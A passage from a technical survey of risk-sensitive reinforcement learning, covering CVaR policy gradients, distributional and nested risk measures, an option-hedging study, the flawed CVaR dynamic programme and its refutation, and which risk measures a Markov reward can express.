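The estimator discards every run above the threshold. Such a run has no shortfall, so making it slightly more or less likely does not change the expected shortfall. The remaining weights $R_i-\hat v$ are negative or zero, so the agent learns only by making the actions of its worst runs less likely, and never directly from a success.

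In an ordinary policy gradient, subtracting a constant from every return leaves the gradient unchanged on average. Here the constant has to be the VaR, because $D$ does not average to zero over the worst runs alone. If we left out the VaR and added 1000 to every return, the best policy would stay the same, but the estimate would include 1000 times the average $D$ of the worst runs. The agent would then make the actions that led to those runs more likely. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which the error from leaving out the VaR can be arbitrarily large.

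Their own estimator is slightly biased because the sample quantile is biased, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. The policy converges to a local optimum if the number of runs per update grows during training, even very slowly.

The method was tested on Tetris, where clearing one line scored 1 and clearing four at once scored 16, so waiting for a big clearance could earn more points but was risky. At a risk level of 0.05 and with 1000 games per update, the learned policy had a lower average score than one trained with an ordinary policy gradient, but a higher CVaR. It avoided deep wells, gaps one column wide that can score highly when filled but make the stack higher. The policy used only the current state, although the best plan for CVaR may also depend on the running total.

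In *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) developed similar methods for a combination of the mean and CVaR. Some are actor-critic methods, in which one set of parameters (the critic) estimates values and another (the actor) chooses actions. The methods also converge to local optima.

Discarding most runs leaves little data to learn from. At a risk level of 0.05, only 50 of 1000 games are used. Tamar and colleagues also ran a test at a risk level of 0.01 with 200 games, which leaves two. In that test, they used importance sampling, which draws bad outcomes more often than they really occur and reweights them to compensate, and training converged more than twice as fast. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still describes sample inefficiency as a significant challenge for CVaR policy gradients, and reports that adding quantile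 gradients reduces it substantially.

### Blindness to success

More runs do not help if the worst ones are all equally bad. Suppose an agent chooses between a new method that always returns 10 and an old one that always returns 0, and picks the new one with probability $p$. At a risk level of 0.1, its CVaR is 0 for every $p$ up to 0.9, because the worst tenth of runs all return 0. The estimated threshold is also 0, so every weight $R_i-\hat v$ is zero and the agent does not learn. Only above 0.9 does the CVaR rise, from 0 to 10. An agent that starts at $p=0.2$ never reaches that range, even though it uses the new method in a fifth of its runs and that method is better and carries no risk.

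Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem "blindness to success". To address it, they start training at a risk level $\alpha'$ near 1 and gradually lower it to the intended $\alpha$. In the example, the score at $\alpha'=1$ is the mean, $10p$, which always increases with $p$. At lower levels, the gradient is positive as long as the share of failures, $1-p$, is below $\alpha'$. The schedule therefore works if the agent improves faster than the risk level falls.

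However, an agent trained at a level near 1 could learn to ignore risk. To prevent this, the method also changes which runs the agent sees. It uses the cross-entropy method to repeatedly shift the distribution of training conditions toward those under which the worst returns occurred. The agent can then use most of each batch and still learn mainly from dangerous situations. The trainer must be able to control some of the conditions that make a run dangerous, which is easier in a simulator than in the real world.

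### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in 2017, learns the distribution of the return instead of only its mean. Let $Z(s,a)$ be the random return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. It satisfies the distributional Bellman equation

$$Z(s,a)\overset{d}{=}r(s,a)+\gamma Z(S',A')$$

where $S'$ and $A'$ are the next state and action, and the sign means that both sides have the same distribution. Averaging both sides gives the usual equation for the mean return.

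A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so Dabney and colleagues (2018) stored a fixed number of its quantiles at evenly spaced levels. After each transition, the agent discounts the quantiles stored for the next state and action, adds the reward, and treats the results as samples of the return. It then adjusts each stored quantile as VaR-Q-learning does. Any distortion risk measure is approximately a weighted sum of the stored quantiles. With ten quantiles, for example, CVaR at 0.2 is the average of the lowest two.

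This suggests a simple way to make an agent risk-averse, which is to choose the action with the highest CVaR, or another distorted mean, in every state:

$$A'=\arg\max_{a'}\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(Z(S',a')\big)$$

According to *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024), Lim and Malik (2022) gave counterexamples in which this rule converges to neither the best static policy nor the best nested one.

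The tree in the first section shows both failures at a risk level of 0.2. An agent following the rule takes the safe option in the bad branch, so it misses the plan with the best static CVaR, which is to gamble there. If that branch offers only the gamble, the agent enters the tree even when it could accept a sure loss of 60 instead, although the sure loss has the better nested CVaR.

On a tree like this, the rule gives the plan that Strotz's sophisticated agent would choose. An agent that follows the rule has stable plans but may do badly on the measure its designer chose, as the distributional agent did on the machine replacement problem in the tests of VaR-Q-learning.

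An agent that learns the distribution must also decide which actions to try. In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) encouraged exploration by moving some probability from the lower tail of each estimated distribution to the upper tail. This makes uncertain actions look better, so the agent tries them and learns how risky they are. They proved convergence for policy evaluation when the agent can store a separate entry for every state.

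### Carrying a threshold

In Lim and Malik's repair, the agent carries a threshold from step to step, as in Bäuerle and Ott's recursion, but takes its starting threshold from the distribution it has learned instead of trying every possible value. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization* reports that the best CVaR policy is a fixed point of this procedure, so an agent that finds it will keep it. It also reports that the procedure's behaviour from other policies is generally unknown.

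There can be more than one fixed point. In the earlier example with the disaster, the agent chose between a certain 10 and a gamble on 30 or 0. If its current policy is to gamble, its VaR at 0.2 is 30. With that threshold, the expected shortfall is 15.7 for the gamble and 31 for the safe action, so the agent keeps gambling. If its current policy is to play safe, the threshold is 10 and it keeps playing safe, which gives a higher CVaR.

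The agent can avoid this trap by learning the best action for every threshold and then searching for the best starting one. Xie (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning in Continuous Time with Application to Dynamic Portfolio Selection*, does this for objectives of the form

$$\sup_\eta\big\{\eta+\mathbb{E}[\varphi(R-\eta)]\big\}$$

where $\varphi$ is a concave function. CVaR, the variance penalty and entropic risk all have this form. The agent adds the reward so far and the accumulated discount to its state.

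Xie tested the method on an investor who divides one dollar between two risky assets and maximises the mean minus half the variance of final wealth. An equal split scored 1.217, the learned policy 1.437 and the true optimum 1.453. The learned policy took more risk than the optimum, with a standard deviation of 0.87 against 0.72. Xie understates the increase in volatility by calling it slight, since the equal split had a standard deviation of only 0.10. The variance penalty is too light for the test to show much about whether the method can learn to be cautious.

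### Nested measures from small batches

Nested measures require no threshold or running total, but the agent has to estimate the risk of each step. An average over next states is easy to learn because every observed transition gives an unbiased sample of it. To estimate most risk measures, the agent would have to return to the same state and sample many next states.

Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, get around this by choosing a measure that is itself an average. The agent draws a small batch of next states and scores the batch, and the measure is the average of such scores. For rewards and batches of two, their example is

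$$(1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}[V(S')]+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{V(S'_1),V(S'_2)\}\big]$$

where $S'_1$ and $S'_2$ are independent draws and $\kappa$ sets the degree of risk aversion. This is a mild distortion measure that at most doubles the weight of the worst outcomes. For the ten successive 10% chances of losing 1 in the previous section, $\kappa=1$ gives a loss of 1.9, because the worse of two draws is a loss with probability $1-0.9^2=0.19$. Nested CVaR at 0.1 gave 10. The agent still needs two next states from the same state and action, so it needs a simulator.

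To handle large problems, the method estimates each action's value as a weighted sum of features. The proof assumes that the risk of every step is also a weighted sum of a limited number of unknown risk measures, with the same features as weights. Under this assumption, the total gap between the agent's results and the best possible ones over $K$ runs grows no faster than $\sqrt K$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average gap shrinks to zero. However, with batches of size $N$ and $H$ steps, the bound contains a factor of $N^{H-1}$. With batches of two, this factor is 128 for eight steps and over 500,000 for twenty. Mixing in the mean reduces the base of this factor, but Ruszczyński and Zhang cite a result for entropic risk showing that exponential growth is unavoidable in general.

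The experiments compared the method at $\kappa=0.5$ with a version that ignored risk. In the assignment task, eight jobs of random value arrive one at a time, and the agent matches each to one of eight workers of differing ability. In each of the investment task's eight rounds, the agent divides three units of capital among five options whose average payoffs are unknown.

| Task | Mean, ignoring risk | Mean, risk-averse | Standard deviation, ignoring risk | Standard deviation, risk-averse |
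|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment, certain rewards | 2.449 | 2.432 | 0.608 | 0.585 |
| Assignment, random rewards | 2.452 | 2.427 | 0.882 | 0.871 |
| Investment | 13.01 | 12.96 | 2.41 | 2.34 |

The risk-averse agent's results had a slightly lower mean and a slightly smaller spread, and Ruszczyński and Zhang note that risk is hard to control in the assignment task. In a four-round version of the investment task, risk aversion sometimes also raised the mean. They suggest that it made the agent less sensitive to errors in its crude features, which fits the view that nested measures protect against a wrong model. These experiments used a faster variant of the algorithm that the proof does not cover. Neither task contains a rare disaster, so the experiments do not test whether the agent would avoid one.

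### Hedging an option for a year

Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, compared nested and static CVaR over a much longer run. Their agent has sold an option on a basket of four bank stocks and trades the stocks every day for 252 days to offset what it may owe. They call nested CVaR with one step per day "dynamic CVaR".

The agent learns the risk of each day from single transitions by using elicitability. A quantity is elicitable if it minimises the average of some loss function, as the mean minimises the average squared error. VaR and CVaR are elicitable together. Let $y$ be a random cost, $v$ a guess at its VaR and $e$ a guess at the average of its worst fraction $\alpha$. One suitable loss function is

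$$\log(e+C)+\frac{v+\frac1\alpha(y-v)^++C}{e+C}$$

where the constant $C$ keeps the denominator positive. For any fixed $e$, the best $v$ minimises the average of $v+\frac1\alpha(y-v)^+$, which is the threshold formula for costs. The minimum is the CVaR, and setting the derivative with respect to $e$ to zero then gives $e=\mathrm{CVaR}$. For each day, $y$ is the next day's cost plus the estimated score of everything after it.

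Nested costs accumulate over 252 days, and loss functions like this one become flat when $e$ is large. Zhang and Godin therefore divided the year into blocks and shifted the values in each block by a constant. These shifts cannot change the best actions because the risk measure is cash-additive. Without them, training was unstable or failed.

The accuracy of the nested cost estimates also depended on the loss function. Two of the six loss functions tried were checked at a risk level of 0.05 against a slower method that simulates many next states. The logarithmic loss gave an estimate of 137, against 150 from the slower method, and a flatter loss based on a ratio gave 108, against 154. These nested costs are also hard to relate to what the seller will actually lose. The figure of 137 is more than eight times the static CVaR of the total cost under the policy trained for static CVaR.

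Over 10,000 simulated years, the average loss in the worst 5% of years was 4.16 for the static policy and 4.89 for the nested policy with the logarithmic loss function. The nested policy's results varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.71 against 2.64, but it lost 1.11 on average, while the static policy gained 0.22. The static policy did better on its own measure even though Zhang and Godin left the cash balance, which is part of the running total, out of the state.

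Zhang and Godin then tested the same two policies on options with less time to run. With ten months left, the worst-5% loss was 4.16 for the static policy and 4.34 for the nested one. With six months left, the losses were 4.35 and 3.64, and with two months left, 4.63 and 3.58. They attribute the static policy's worsening results to time inconsistency and take this as a reason to use nested measures. That is a good argument if someone will judge the agent afresh partway through the year, but a weaker one if only the full-year result matters. A static policy trained on six-month options might also have done better on them than one trained for a year.

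The same experiments show how badly learning can go when the risk level is very low. The next table gives the average loss in the worst 1% of simulated years for policies trained at four risk levels.

| Risk level in training | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR, logarithmic loss function | Nested CVaR, ratio loss function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 5.29 | 6.57 | 6.35 |
| 0.05 | 5.26 | 6.50 | 6.99 |
| 0.025 | 5.36 | 7.61 | 7.59 |
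| 0.01 | 9.42 | 10.97 | 8.81 |

The static agent trained to minimise exactly this loss, at a level of 0.01, did far worse than the one trained at 0.05. Zhang and Godin suggest that too few runs reached the extreme tail for training to be stable. They used a fixed random seed, so another seed might give a different figure. On these results, a designer worried about the worst 1% of years would have done better to train the agent on the worst 5%.

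## A dynamic programme for CVaR and its refutation, 2015 to 2025

Bäuerle and Ott's exact method for CVaR adds a remaining threshold, which can be any number, to the state. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, instead proposed adding the current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. A single backward calculation would then give the best plan for every state and every starting risk level. Other researchers built on the method for eight years before Hau and colleagues showed that it can return the wrong plan.

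### Dividing the worst runs among branches

The method rests on a formula by Pflug and Pichler for the CVaR of a fixed plan. Suppose the first step leads to branch $i$ with probability $p_i$. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_{q}\sum_i\frac{p_iq_i}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{q_i}(R\mid i)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_ip_iq_i=\alpha,\quad 0\le q_i\le1$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of branch $i$'s runs that count towards the worst fraction $\alpha$ of all runs. For any allowed shares, the sum is the average return over the worst fraction $q_i$ of each branch's runs, which together have probability $\alpha$. No such set can have a lower average than the worst fraction $\alpha$ of all runs, and one choice of shares picks out exactly those runs.

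For the gamble plan in the first section's tree, at a risk level of 0.2, the share is 1 on the bad branch and 0 on the good one. The formula therefore correctly gives $-40$, the bad branch's mean.

Chow and colleagues also interpret CVaR as protection against a wrong model. They show that the adversary in CVaR's worst-case formula can change the transition probabilities at every step, as long as the factors by which it multiplies them have a product of at most $1/\alpha$ along any run.

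### From evaluating a plan to choosing one

To choose actions as well, Chow and colleagues put the formula into a Bellman equation, given here for rewards:

$$V(s,\alpha)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_q\sum_{s'}\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)\,q_{s'}}{\alpha}\,V(s',q_{s'})\Big\}$$

The shares must satisfy $\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q_{s'}=\alpha$. After moving to $s'$, the agent continues with $q_{s'}$ as its new risk level. Each application of the equation shrinks errors by the factor $\gamma$, so value iteration converges. Because the risk level is continuous, the algorithm computes values on a grid of levels and interpolates between them. Chow and colleagues claimed that the solution was the best achievable CVaR, gave bounds on the interpolation error, and tested the algorithm on route planning with thousands of states.

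However, the equation needs an assumption that Pflug and Pichler's formula does not. In their formula, the plan is fixed first and the minimum over shares comes second, so the best CVaR is

$$\max_\pi\min_q\sum_i\frac{p_iq_i}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{CVaR}^{\pi}_{q_i}(R\mid i)$$

In the Bellman equation, $V(s',q_{s'})$ is already maximised over later actions, so the agent chooses them after the shares are known. This replaces a maximum of minima with a minimum of maxima, which can be higher but never lower. The equation is correct only if the two are equal.

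Several groups adopted the method before anyone disproved this equality. Hau and colleagues list a faster version by Stanko and Macek (2019), a safety analysis of control systems by Chapman and colleagues (2019), and an extension by Rigter and colleagues (2021) to agents that are uncertain which MDP they face. Jin and colleagues (2019) used the method to plan the motion of an automated vehicle among human-driven cars. In psychology, Gagne and Dayan included a model with a shifting risk level among their candidate models of how people and animals plan.

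Hau and colleagues suspect the error escaped notice because the method works for evaluating a fixed plan. They say Chapman and colleagues had hinted at the problem, and they thank Chow for comments that inspired their paper.

### A reported value that no plan achieves

Their counterexample has one decision and uses a risk level of 0.5. The agent starts in one of two equally likely states. The first state gives 10. In the second, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 with probability 0.6.

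With the safe action, every run in the worst half returns 0, so the CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the losses of 50, which have probability 0.2, and enough of the returns of 10 to make up the remaining 0.3. The CVaR is $(0.2\times(-50)+0.3\times10)/0.5=-14$. The agent should therefore take the safe action, which gives the best CVaR of 0.

To see what the programme does, let $q$ be the share of the choice state's runs that count among the worst half. Since both states have probability 0.5, the share in the other state is $1-q$. The sum in Pflug and Pichler's formula is then

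$$\text{safe: }10-10q\qquad\qquad\text{gamble: }\max\{10-60q,\ 90q-50\}$$

The gamble's curve falls until $q=0.4$ because raising $q$ up to that point replaces returns of 10 with losses of 50. Beyond it, raising $q$ replaces returns of 10 with gains of 100, so the curve rises.

| Share $q$ | Safe | Gamble | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 8 | −2 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
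| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The CVaR of each action is the lowest value on its own curve, which is 0 for the safe action and $-14$ for the gamble. The programme takes the higher curve at each $q$ and then finds the lowest value of the result, which is 4, at $q=0.6$, where the curves cross. A finer grid of risk levels does not help, because 4 is the exact solution of the programme's equation.

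Choosing at random does not achieve 4 either, even though random choices make the order of the maximum and the minimum irrelevant in an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. If the agent gambles with probability 0.1, the average of the two curves, weighted by the probability of each choice, never falls below 4. But the agent's actual CVaR is $-1.4$, because the worst half of its runs includes every run in which it gambled and lost.

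In this example, the agent may still act correctly. At a risk level of 0.6, the gamble and the safe action both have a CVaR of 0, so the programme can choose either. If it chooses the safe action, only the reported value is wrong.

### A wrong plan

Hau and colleagues give another example in which the plan is wrong too. The two starting states are again equally likely, and one gives 200. In the other, the agent has three options:

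- a certain 0;
- a moderate bet that loses 100 or gains 400 with equal chance;
- a bold bet that loses 600 with probability 0.25 and gains 600 with probability 0.75.

The table gives the CVaR of the whole run for each option at three starting risk levels. The last column gives the share of runs that reach the choice state and count among the worst, out of all runs that reach it, when the agent takes the best option.

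| Starting risk level | Certain 0 | Moderate bet | Bold bet | Share under the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −100 | −200 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 66.7 | 100 | 133.3 | 0.5 |

At a starting level of 0.5, the moderate bet is best, with a CVaR of 50, but the programme never selects it. The certain 0 has the highest curve for shares below 0.5, and the bold bet has the highest for shares above it. These two curves cross at 0.5, where both have a value of 100 and the moderate bet has a value of 50. The programme therefore gives a value of 100 and returns either the certain 0 or the bold bet, each of which has a true CVaR of 0.

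The moderate bet is a compromise that does reasonably well whatever the shares are. This is useful to an agent that must commit to an action before the shares are set, but not to one that could choose afterwards.

The loss can be much larger. If the bold bet's stakes rise from 600 to 1000, its true CVaR falls to $-100$, but the programme still reports 100 and may still return that bet. Hau and colleagues find that the loss has no upper limit and that the failure can occur at any starting risk level strictly between 0 and 1.

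### Where the gap comes from

Godbout and Durand looked for the cause by asking what the programme's value means for a policy whose actions depend on the current risk level. They call the difference between this value and the policy's actual CVaR the evaluation gap, and prove that it is never negative. For a given policy, there is no gap exactly when we can assign a risk level to each point of every possible run so that three conditions hold:

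- The level starts at $\alpha$ and ends at $\alpha$ times the factor by which the worst-case distribution multiplies the probability of that run.
- At each step, the average of the next levels, weighted by the true transition probabilities, equals the current level.
- At each point, the policy prescribes the action that the agent actually takes there when it sees the assigned level.

In the example with three options, the programme can return a policy that takes the certain 0 at risk levels up to 0.5 and the bold bet at higher levels. The programme sets the level in the choice state to 0.5, so the agent takes the certain 0. The worst half of runs is then all the runs through the choice state, so the first two conditions require a level of 1 there. But at level 1 the policy takes the bold bet, which violates the third condition.

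The value of 100 is based on the assumption that the agent would switch to the bold bet if the choice state made up more of the worst runs. But the agent takes the certain 0 every time it reaches that state, and its CVaR is 0.

Godbout and Durand also analyse a policy that takes the certain 0 when the risk level is below 0.5 and the moderate bet when it is 0.5 or above. Its value and its actual CVaR are both 50. The best plan can be written as a rule based on the risk level, but the programme selects a different policy, whose value is inflated to 100. A policy that ignores the risk level always satisfies the third condition, which is why the method works for evaluating a fixed plan.

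A designer can still use the programme's value as an upper bound, apart from any error due to the grid. If the returned plan's CVaR, estimated by simulation, matches the reported value, no other plan can do better. If it is lower, the gap between the two is the most that a better plan could gain. Godbout and Durand leave open how to detect a gap without evaluating the plan separately, and whether every plan has a version based on risk levels without one.

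### One policy for every starting risk level

Chow and colleagues had presented solving for all risk levels at once as a major advantage. Godbout and Durand prove that in some problems no single policy based on the state and the current risk level is best for every starting risk level, so no algorithm can find one.

Their proof uses the same three options. In the table, the best option is the certain 0 at a starting level of 0.25, the moderate bet at 0.5 and the bold bet at 0.75. The matching risk level in the choice state is 0.5 in all three cases. To be optimal at all three starting levels, a single policy would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same risk level.

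An agent could avoid the conflict by also remembering its starting level, but it would then store a separate policy for each starting level. Godbout and Durand recommend training a policy for each risk level of interest, as users of the threshold method already do. They still see practical value in tracking the risk level, because the same grid between 0 and 1 works for any task, whereas the range of possible reward totals depends on the task.

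### Entropic value at risk

The refutation does not affect the method that tracks accumulated reward, or the corresponding recursion for VaR, which involves two maximisations. It does extend to entropic value at risk (EVaR), which adapts entropic risk so that the designer sets a risk level instead of $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(R)=\sup_{\beta>0}\Big\{-\tfrac1\beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta R}]}{\alpha}\Big\}$$

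EVaR is also the lowest mean an adversary can cause by changing the probabilities, if the relative entropy between the new and true probabilities is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$. It is never higher than CVaR at the same level.

Ni and Lai (2022) proposed dividing the risk level among branches for EVaR, much as Pflug and Pichler had done for CVaR. Hau and colleagues show that this fails even when the agent has no decisions to make. In their example, the return is 1 or 0 with equal probability and the risk level is 0.75. Ni and Lai's formula caps each branch's risk level at 1, so the adversary can raise the probability of 0 only to $0.5/0.75=2/3$, and the formula gives 0.33. EVaR itself limits only the relative entropy, which allows the adversary to raise that probability to about 0.86, so the true EVaR is about 0.14.

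Hau and colleagues correct the formula by letting the adversary choose the new branch probabilities $\zeta_i$ and the risk levels $q_i$ separately:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(R)=\inf_{\zeta,q}\sum_i\zeta_i\,\mathrm{EVaR}_{q_i}(R\mid i)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\zeta_i\Big(\log\frac{\zeta_i}{p_i}+\log\frac1{q_i}\Big)\le\log\frac1\alpha$$

The total allowance of $\log(1/\alpha)$ now covers both changes to the branch probabilities and changes within branches. The corrected formula gives the EVaR of any fixed plan. An agent that uses it to choose actions must again exchange a maximum with a minimum, and can choose a suboptimal plan as a result.

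## What a Markov reward can express, 2019 to 2024

For most risk measures, no Markov reward exists whose expected value ranks policies as the risk measure does. Two small examples are enough to prove this. If such a reward existed for CVaR or entropic risk, a designer could give it to an ordinary agent that maximises expected reward, and would not need a special algorithm.

### Two short proofs

Suppose an agent acts twice, each time gaining or losing 1. It chooses its first action by tossing a fair coin. For the second, it can repeat the first action, do the opposite, or toss the coin again.

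| Second action | Possible totals | Variance | CVaR at 0.5 | Entropic risk, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 2 or −2 | 4 | −2 | −1.33 |
| New toss | 2, 0 or −2 | 2 | −1 | −0.87 |
| Opposite of the first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under all three policies, the agent gains with probability 0.5 at the first step and 0.5 at the second. If any other Markov reward replaces the payments, even one that differs between the two steps, the expected total is half the sum of the four possible rewards under every policy. Every Markov reward therefore ranks the three policies equally, while the risk measures in the table do not.

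The same reasoning works in any MDP with a fixed discount factor, because the expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad x(s,a)=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{P}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

The weights $x(s,a)$ are the policy's occupancies, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Two policies with the same occupancies have the same expected reward. The policies in the table differ only in how one action depends on an earlier one, which occupancies do not measure.

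The other proof needs only one decision. If an agent tosses a coin at the start to choose between two plans, its occupancies are the average of the two plans' occupancies, so its expected reward is also the average of theirs. CVaR does not average in this way. At a risk level of 0.5, a sure 0 scores 0. A gamble that loses 10 with probability 0.25 and otherwise gains 10 also scores 0, because its worst half contains losses and gains in equal parts. Tossing a coin between them gives $-10$ with probability 0.125, 0 with probability 0.5 and 10 with probability 0.375, and the worst half of these outcomes averages $-2.5$. A Markov reward that ranks the two plans equal must also rank the coin toss equal to them, so it cannot reproduce CVaR's ordering.

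### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. From 2019, several researchers worked out what an agent's or a designer's preferences must be like for this to be true. They began with the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, applied to probability distributions over histories:

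- Completeness: for any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- Independence: mixing $A$ and $B$ with the same $C$, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

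Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they rank distributions by the expected value of some utility $u$ of the history. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that such preferences can always be expressed by a reward equal to the change in $u$ at each step. But this reward may depend on the entire history, so a Markov reward requires a further axiom.

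Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add memorylessness. If one continuation is better than another from some state, it must still be better after any history that ends in that state. A utility function is unique up to its zero point and its scale, so a first step $t$ can change only those two things about the utility of what follows. Hence

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+m(t)\,u(h)$$

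where $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ put before it. Each step has a reward $r(t)$ and also a positive multiplier $m(t)$ on everything that comes later. The best action still depends only on the current state, because past multipliers scale all the remaining options alike.

A plain sum of rewards requires every multiplier to be 1, which memorylessness alone does not guarantee. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive this condition from a stronger axiom, additivity. Under additivity, changing what happened before two continuations cannot affect the comparison, even when each continuation is only one branch of a larger lottery.

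Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued for multipliers that vary with the state and action and may exceed 1. Bowling and colleagues instead keep them between 0 and 1 and treat them as discounts $\gamma(t)$. Their axiom requires that putting $t$ before both $A$ and $B$ multiply the difference in their value by $\gamma(t)$. They express this without numbers, as indifference between two mixtures. With $\gamma(t)=1$, the agent must be indifferent between these two coin tosses:

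- $t$ followed by $A$ on heads, and $B$ on tails;
- $t$ followed by $B$ on heads, and $A$ on tails.

Some Markov reward, with discounts $\gamma(t)$ that may vary from step to step, represents the preferences exactly when they satisfy this axiom and the four older ones. If every $\gamma(t)$ is 1, the axiom is equivalent to additivity. If $\gamma(t)$ can be any positive number, it is equivalent to memorylessness.

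### Which axioms the risk measures break

Any objective that gives each distribution a number is complete and transitive, so it can violate only the other axioms. The table applies those axioms to measures of an undiscounted total.

| Objective | Independence | Continuity | Memorylessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Entropic risk | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Expected utility with losses counted three times | Holds | Holds | Fails |
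| CVaR | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Variance penalty | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| VaR | Fails | Fails | Holds |

CVaR and VaR violate independence, the axiom that Hammond defended and Machina rejected. In the first section's tree, mixing both actions with an 80% chance of 10 reverses their order. The variance penalty also violates independence. With $c=0.3$, a sure 10 scores higher than a sure 0, but if each is mixed equally with a sure 0, the first becomes a coin toss between 10 and 0 that scores $-2.5$, while the second still scores 0. VaR also violates continuity. Any mixture of 10 and 0 has a VaR of either 10 or 0, so no mixture is exactly as good as a sure 5.

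All three measures nevertheless satisfy memorylessness, because a certain reward that the agent has already received adds the same amount to every score. The agent in the first section that counts losses three times over violates memorylessness, since it accepted a bet after winning 40 but refused the same bet after winning nothing.

Only the mean satisfies additivity. Suppose one coin toss pays 1 on heads and $-1$ on tails, and another pays $-1$ on heads and 1 on tails. They have the same distribution, so every measure in the table ranks them equally. If both tosses pay an extra 5 on heads, the totals are 6 or $-1$ for the first and 4 or 1 for the second. Additivity still requires a tie, but every risk-averse measure in the table ranks the second toss higher, as does VaR at any level below 0.5.

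Entropic risk comes closest to a Markov reward. The utility $1-e^{-\beta R}$ ranks plans as entropic risk does, and if the next step pays $r$ and the rest of the run returns $R'$,

$$1-e^{-\beta(r+R')}=\big(1-e^{-\beta r}\big)+e^{-\beta r}\big(1-e^{-\beta R'}\big)$$

This is Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's formula with a reward of $1-e^{-\beta r}$ and a multiplier of $e^{-\beta r}$, so a gain reduces the weight of everything that follows and a loss increases it. Whether entropic risk is expressible therefore depends on which multipliers the definition allows. A designer who may choose a multiplier for each step can express it exactly. If the multipliers cannot exceed 1, as Bowling and colleagues require, this works only when no reward is negative, although in a run of fixed length the designer can first add a constant to every reward. The two-step example showed that entropic risk cannot be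 expressed with the fixed discount factor of an ordinary MDP.

When rewards are non-negative, the multiplier can be read as the probability that the run continues after each step. Otherwise, with probability $1-e^{-\beta r}$, the agent wins a prize of 1 and the run ends. An ordinary agent in this altered process maximises its probability of ever winning, which equals the average of $1-e^{-\beta R}$ in the original process. But this construction changes the transition probabilities as well as the reward.

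If the original rewards are discounted, entropic risk fails memorylessness too, as Jaquette's example shows.

Bowling and colleagues argue that a Markov reward cannot express the variance penalty because the penalty violates their new axiom. Their example is much like Mannor and Tsitsiklis's, in which the agent can offset a random first payment with its second. If $c$ exceeds 2, offsetting the first payment is the best plan. Bowling and colleagues suggest adding the first payment to the state. A reward on the larger state can make this plan optimal, but it cannot reproduce the variance penalty's whole ranking of policies. This is because the penalty also violates independence, which expected reward satisfies whatever the state contains.

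A hard limit on expected damage conflicts with the same axiom. If the limit is 1, a plan with a reward of 5 and no damage is better than one with a reward of 10 and a damage of 2, which breaks the limit. But the order reverses if each plan is mixed equally with doing nothing. The riskier plan then has an expected reward of 5 and an expected damage of 1, which is allowed, while the safer plan has an expected reward of only 2.5. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained MDPs, in which an agent maximises one reward subject to limits on others, and show that such limits can also violate continuity.

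None of this settles whether a designer should want to break an axiom. Hammond's argument gives some reason to treat independence as a requirement of rationality, but there is much less reason to treat additivity as one. An agent may violate additivity simply because it cares whether its losses accumulate in the same run.

### Three notions of a task

What a reward can express also depends on what the designer wants it to convey. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three kinds of task:

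- a set of acceptable policies, which the reward must make better than all others;
- an order of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- an order of runs of a given length, which may also be incomplete.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (Abel et al., 2021) studies finite environments with a fixed discount factor and compares only deterministic stationary policies. It proves that, for each kind of task it considers, no Markov reward can express some cases.

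In one of their examples, there are two states with the same two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each. Suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does, and write $V_{ij}$ for its expected reward when it takes action $i$ in one state and $j$ in the other. Then

$$V_{12}+V_{21}=V_{11}+V_{22}$$

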